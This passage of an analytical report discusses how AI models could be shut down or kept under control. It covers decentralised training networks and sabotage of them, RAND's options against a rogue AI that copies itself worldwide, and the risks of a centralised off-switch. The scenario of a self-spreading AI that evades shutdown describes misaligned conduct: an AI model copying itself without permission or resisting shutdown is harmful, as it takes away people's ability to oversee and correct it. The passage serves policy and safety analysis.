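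Even a successful shutdown may not last if the weights are public, as in Petals, because anyone with the file can supply the missing part and restart the network. Long's design would instead prevent anyone from assembling a complete copy for less than it would cost to train the model again. If that worked, losing every copy of one part would destroy the model, so this kind of network might be easier to shut down permanently, though it might also be harder to stop in the first place.

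Outsiders might also sabotage the network. Long describes a network that checks only a sample of its members' work and makes them forfeit a deposit if they cheat. A government willing to lose many deposits could join repeatedly and submit bad updates until the training failed. Better checking would make the network more reliable but would also prevent governments from using this emergency measure, perhaps leaving only physical disruption of communications. This method works against training. To sabotage a finished model, a government would have to return false results during inference, which would disrupt answers without damaging the copies that honest members hold.

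Bitcoin offers a partial precedent. In 2021 China, then the largest centre of Bitcoin mining, banned the practice. The network's computing power fell by roughly half within weeks, but the network never stopped, and miners elsewhere had made up the loss by the end of the year. A language model split across many devices would be more fragile, because the devices have to pass results to each other for every token, whereas Bitcoin miners can work separately.

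Long nonetheless argues that decentralisation would reduce the overall risk from frontier AI, for four main reasons:

- shared ownership would leave less power with a few companies and weaken their incentive to race each other;
- smaller countries could contribute computing power and gain a say in how models behave;
- everyone could see the training data and methods, which would make hidden flaws easier to find;
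- nobody could take the weights away and remove the safeguards in private, so changes would need the members' agreement.

The last is an advantage over ordinary open-weight models, but it depends on weights that nobody can extract, and Long's paper leaves the technical details of such a system to later work. No system in 2024 combined all the features that large-scale decentralised training requires. Long also overstates what transparency can do in saying that public data and methods would remove the whole risk of secretly altered models. An auditor who has every document in a training set can still miss the few that cause the alteration.

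The claim about power is more plausible, though members with the most hardware would have the most influence, and a majority might vote for a harmful use that paid well. Rival networks could also race each other, as companies do. Long does not weigh the claimed benefits against the No-Off Problem in any detail, so the conclusion that total risk would fall is mostly opinion.

### An AI system that has spread by itself

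An AI system is harder to shut down if it copies itself to machines around the world without permission than if people decide where it runs. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes that a self-copying system threatens catastrophe and considers three options that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. The paper finds none of them reliable.

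One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. The effect on computers is very uncertain, partly because ordinary buildings would shield them. The pulse could do enormous damage to power grids and other essential services, and other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. People might also end up less able to fight the AI than before.

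Another option is to shut down the internet. This might slow the system's spread and stop its copies from coordinating, but it would not remove them. The internet has so many alternative routes, in so many countries, that a complete shutdown is probably infeasible, and a capable AI might get around a partial one. A shutdown would also cut connections that banks, public safety services and industrial control systems depend on.

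The remaining option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue system needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this more promising and far less destructive, though still highly speculative. The defenders could run their programs in whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to use whatever machines it could find. But programs with enough independence to defeat the rogue system might also escape control, and strictly limiting them might make them fail.

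These findings cover only drastic measures that one country could take across the whole world. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and thinks these would probably be better where the targets are known. Agreements with other countries before a crisis could make more such measures available. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

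Large models need a lot of hardware, which would help the defenders somewhat. A model the size of GLM-5.2 is far too big to hide on a phone, so investigators could begin with data centres, company servers and the few desktops with enough memory. A system that split itself between many smaller machines would be harder to find, but also much slower. The defenders' advantage will shrink as smaller models become more capable. Vermeer's main conclusion is that governments should put their effort into preventing such a crisis.

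### When the off-switch is the danger

A shutdown that takes effect within hours can do harm just as quickly. Anthropic says that before it withdrew a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix software flaws also lost access to it for at least two weeks. Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

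That process would include an agreed way to judge how serious a weakness is. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting one, which would score a method of bypassing safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily they could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A government with secret intelligence might reasonably disagree, but it would at least have to say which criterion it would score differently.

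Customers who fear a sudden shutdown may move to models that nobody can withdraw. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say it was no coincidence that Z.ai and Rio de Janeiro published their models so soon after the directive. Both could at least have timed their announcements to follow it. The Japanese company Sakana also advertised a model as free of export-control risk, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open weights so that they could control their own fate. Some of this is salesmanship, but it still suggests a problem for safety, because an off-switch cannot reach customers who leave hosted models for this reason.

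Central control can also cause widespread failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A mistaken order to withdraw a model from every phone or hospital computer could cause similar disruption, and so could an attacker who gained control of the update system. Hospitals could protect themselves by keeping a second model on their own machines, but a regulator could not switch off that backup.

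More selective switches would avoid some of this. If Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans, although it would have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of people. It could also have blocked only the disputed requests, as its new classifier later did, and left the model running for all others. Both methods work only while requests pass through a company's servers.
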